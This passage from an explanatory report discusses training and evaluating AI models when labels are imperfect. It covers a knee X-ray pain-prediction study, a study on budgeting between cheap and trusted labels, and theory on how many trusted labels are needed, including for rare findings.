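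Researchers therefore trained a network to predict patients' own pain scores from 25,049 knee X-rays, without using the radiologists' grades as labels. They tested it on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 other patients. Black patients' pain scores were worse by 10.6 points on average. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced this gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's predictions reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points.

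The network also predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade did within racial groups, which it could not have done just by recognising a patient's race from the X-ray. Its advantage shrank when the researchers removed all Black patients from the training set. It then accounted for about 2.3 times as much of the gap as the radiologists' grade did, compared with 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large but diverse sets.

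This is good evidence that knee X-rays contain information about pain that the standard grade leaves out. It is weaker evidence that radiologists make mistakes, because they were grading damage, not predicting pain. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. The researchers could not determine which features of the knee it used.

Labels based on patient outcomes can still reflect readers' errors. If only patients with a suspicious scan have a biopsy, the biopsy results will contain no cancers that every reader missed. Developers would have to follow the other patients long enough for those cancers to appear, or test some of them even though their scans did not look suspicious.

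### How many trusted labels to buy

Adjudication, extra scans and years of follow-up are expensive, so developers usually have to combine a few trusted labels with many cheap ones. Mallen and Belrose studied how to split a budget between the two kinds in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024), using language models. A small model provided the cheap labels, and each correct label cost as much as ten of them. They trained a larger model first on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones. The table shows the best accuracy for each budget, averaged over three yes-or-no tasks.

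| Budget, in correct labels | Accuracy | Cheap labels as a share of all labels in the best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 100% |
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a very small budget, there are too few correct labels to learn the task from, so cheap, inaccurate labels are more useful. With a large budget, the cheap labels add nothing. In between, the cheap labels teach the model most of the task and the correct ones improve it further. More capable students needed fewer correct labels. GPT-4o mini reached 92% on a broad test of knowledge after training on only ten correct labels, the fewest that OpenAI's service allowed.

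Mallen and Belrose also tried using the correct labels for the examples the partly trained model was least sure about. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of 257 but made no difference at larger budgets. The method could work badly for errors that readers share. A network trained on labels from radiologists who nearly always miss faint nodules will be confident that images containing them are healthy, so it would not select those images for checking.

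Theory gives some guidance on numbers. Li and Cai consider developers who use *n* trusted labels, on randomly chosen images, to decide how much weight to give each of *m* supervisors. If *v*² is an upper limit on the average squared value of the trusted labels for any image, the expected extra squared error from choosing imperfect weights is at most

*v*²(*m* − 1)/*n*.

With five supervisors and *v*² = 1, 400 trusted labels keep it to 0.01. The number of trusted labels needed does not depend on how many features the student uses, so a large network does not need more for this purpose. The result assumes squared error and a student whose output is a linear function of the labels.

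Halving the difference between a student and its supervisor quadruples the number of trusted labels needed to decide whether the student will beat the supervisor. In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 trusted labels were enough to keep the chance of any wrong decision to 10% when the question was the same for every supervisor. When the questions were unrelated, the number needed rose from 175 for two supervisors to 749 for 256 supervisors.

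These numbers are for choosing among supervisors. If all the supervisors make the same error, every weighted average of their labels contains it, and developers have to train on trusted labels to correct it. Statisticians who only want to measure readers' accuracy may need fewer trusted labels. According to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd found in a follow-up that a definitive test on even a small percentage of cases made their estimates insensitive to assumptions about how errors were related.

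Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that if an AI judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

Rare findings require many more trusted labels, because a random sample may contain no examples of them. If a finding appears in 1% of images, 100 randomly chosen images will contain no example of it 37% of the time, and it takes about 300 images to reduce that chance to 5%. The sample must also include images that readers called healthy, because those include the findings they missed. If readers miss one cancer in every 1,000 mammograms they call normal, developers would need trusted labels for about 3,000 of those mammograms to have a 95% chance of including at least one missed cancer.
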